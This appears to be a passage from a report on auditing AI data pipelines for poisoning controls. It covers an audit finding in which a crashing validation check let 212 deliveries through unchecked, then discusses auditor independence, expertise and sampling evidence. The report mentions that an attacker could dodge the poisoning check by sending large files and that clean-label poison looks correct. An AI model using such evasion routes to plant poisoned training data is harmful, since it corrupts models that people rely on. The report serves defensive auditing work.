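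| Element | Finding |
|---|---|
| Condition | Of 59 deliveries chosen at random from 6,240, three entered the approved store with no result from the validation check. A search of all 6,240 then found 212 such deliveries. |
| Criterion | DSP-21 requires measures to prevent data poisoning and to detect it continuously. The platform's own intake standard requires a recorded pass before release. |
| Cause | The check ran out of memory on large files and stopped without recording anything. The release job looked for a recorded failure, found none and copied the files. Nobody received an alert. |
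| Effect | Two models now in use learned from some of the unchecked data. An attacker who knew about the fault could have avoided the check by sending a large file. The auditor did not examine the records for poison. |
| Recommendation | Within 10 days, run the check on the 212 deliveries and investigate any that fail. Within 30 days, make the release job require a recorded pass, and alert the data security manager whenever the check gives no result. |

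Three exceptions in a sample of 59 are consistent with a true exception rate of up to about 13%. The auditor used those exceptions to work out what to search for, and the search showed that the exact rate was 3.4%.

The finding stands even though all 212 deliveries passed when the platform finally ran the check. Either the platform was lucky that the deliveries were clean, or the check missed something. The PCAOB judges a weakness by how likely the controls are to fail and how much harm could follow, whether or not any harm has happened yet.

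The auditor's overall conclusion should be no broader than the tests. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the intake controls operated effectively from January to September 2026, except that the platform released some large files unchecked. The conclusion should not state that the platform's data is free from poison. If the platform had refused to export its logs, the PCAOB's standard would require the auditor to decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

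The Cloud Security Alliance expects the company to track and report progress on each finding and keep evidence of the repair, such as the settings before and after. The auditor should then repeat the failed test, in this case by sending a large seeded file through a copy of the pipeline and checking whether the release job rejects it.

### Who is fit to do the audit

The alliance's control A&A-02 requires an independent assessment at least once a year. It has auditors of orchestration platforms check that the assessors declared any conflicts of interest and were independent of component vendors and the company's own DevOps teams, the engineers who build and run its software. By this standard, a firm that configured the poisoning filter should not test it, and a firm that sells poisoning detectors should not choose the seeds, because it might choose ones its own product catches.

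Declarations don't remove all the pressure on auditors, because the company under audit usually selects and pays the auditor, and may not rehire one who finds a lot of problems the next year. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask to approve the choice of auditor, or to see the test results as well as the auditor's opinion.

Auditors need to understand machine learning to test some controls. An experienced IT auditor can test access lists, approvals and logs without knowing how a neural network learns. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, advises in its introduction to auditing AI that they needn't audit algorithms and should concentrate on governance and on how systems fit together. That's good advice for the first three controls but poor advice for a sanitisation filter. An auditor who can't calculate recall, or doesn't know that clean-label poison looks correct, may accept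 a supplier's demonstration on easy examples. ISACA now offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit, but a small team that pairs an auditor with a machine learning engineer might be more reliable than either working alone.

The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends that platforms verify their assessors' qualifications and methods. A platform could ask candidates how they would choose a sample of deliveries, and reject anyone who would pick from the validation tool's own list.

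### How well such audits work

There is little direct evidence on how auditors test these controls. *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments* (Therrien and Hastings, 2026) covers a neighbouring field, the certification of US defence contractors' cybersecurity. Therrien and Hastings asked certified assessors how many accounts or systems they would check at an organisation with 200 users and four locations. Some proposed 1% to 3% and others 95% to 100%. Twelve of the 17 respondents worked for firms that gave them no sampling method, and only two used a statistical model.

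Those answers differ enough to change the result of an assessment. Suppose 10 of the 200 users have access they shouldn't have. An assessor who checks four accounts at random has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of them, while an assessor who checks 190 is practically certain to.

Therrien and Hastings invited 556 assessors and got only 17 usable replies, so the survey can't show how common each approach is. Assessors annoyed by inconsistency may also have been more likely to reply. But the spread of answers is hard to dismiss, because all the respondents were certified and were given the same scenario. The alliance's DSP-21 checks leave auditors at least as much freedom, and poisoning is less familiar than user accounts.

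HITRUST cites certified organisations that reported no breach over two years as evidence that its approach works. But companies that seek certification may already have been more careful, and HITRUST's account doesn't compare them with similar uncertified companies. Reported breaches are also a poor measure of poisoning, because a company can't report a backdoor it hasn't found in its model.

Newer schemes are too new to have a track record. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that in October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a joint certification for AI systems and agents, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks.

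Testing audit quality directly would not be hard. An organiser could build a pipeline with 20 known faults, such as an unregistered connector, a silenced alert and a release job that ignores crashes, and have several audit firms examine identical copies. Buyers would learn more from the share of faults each firm found than from its certificates, and the alliance could use the faults that every firm missed to decide which checks to rewrite.
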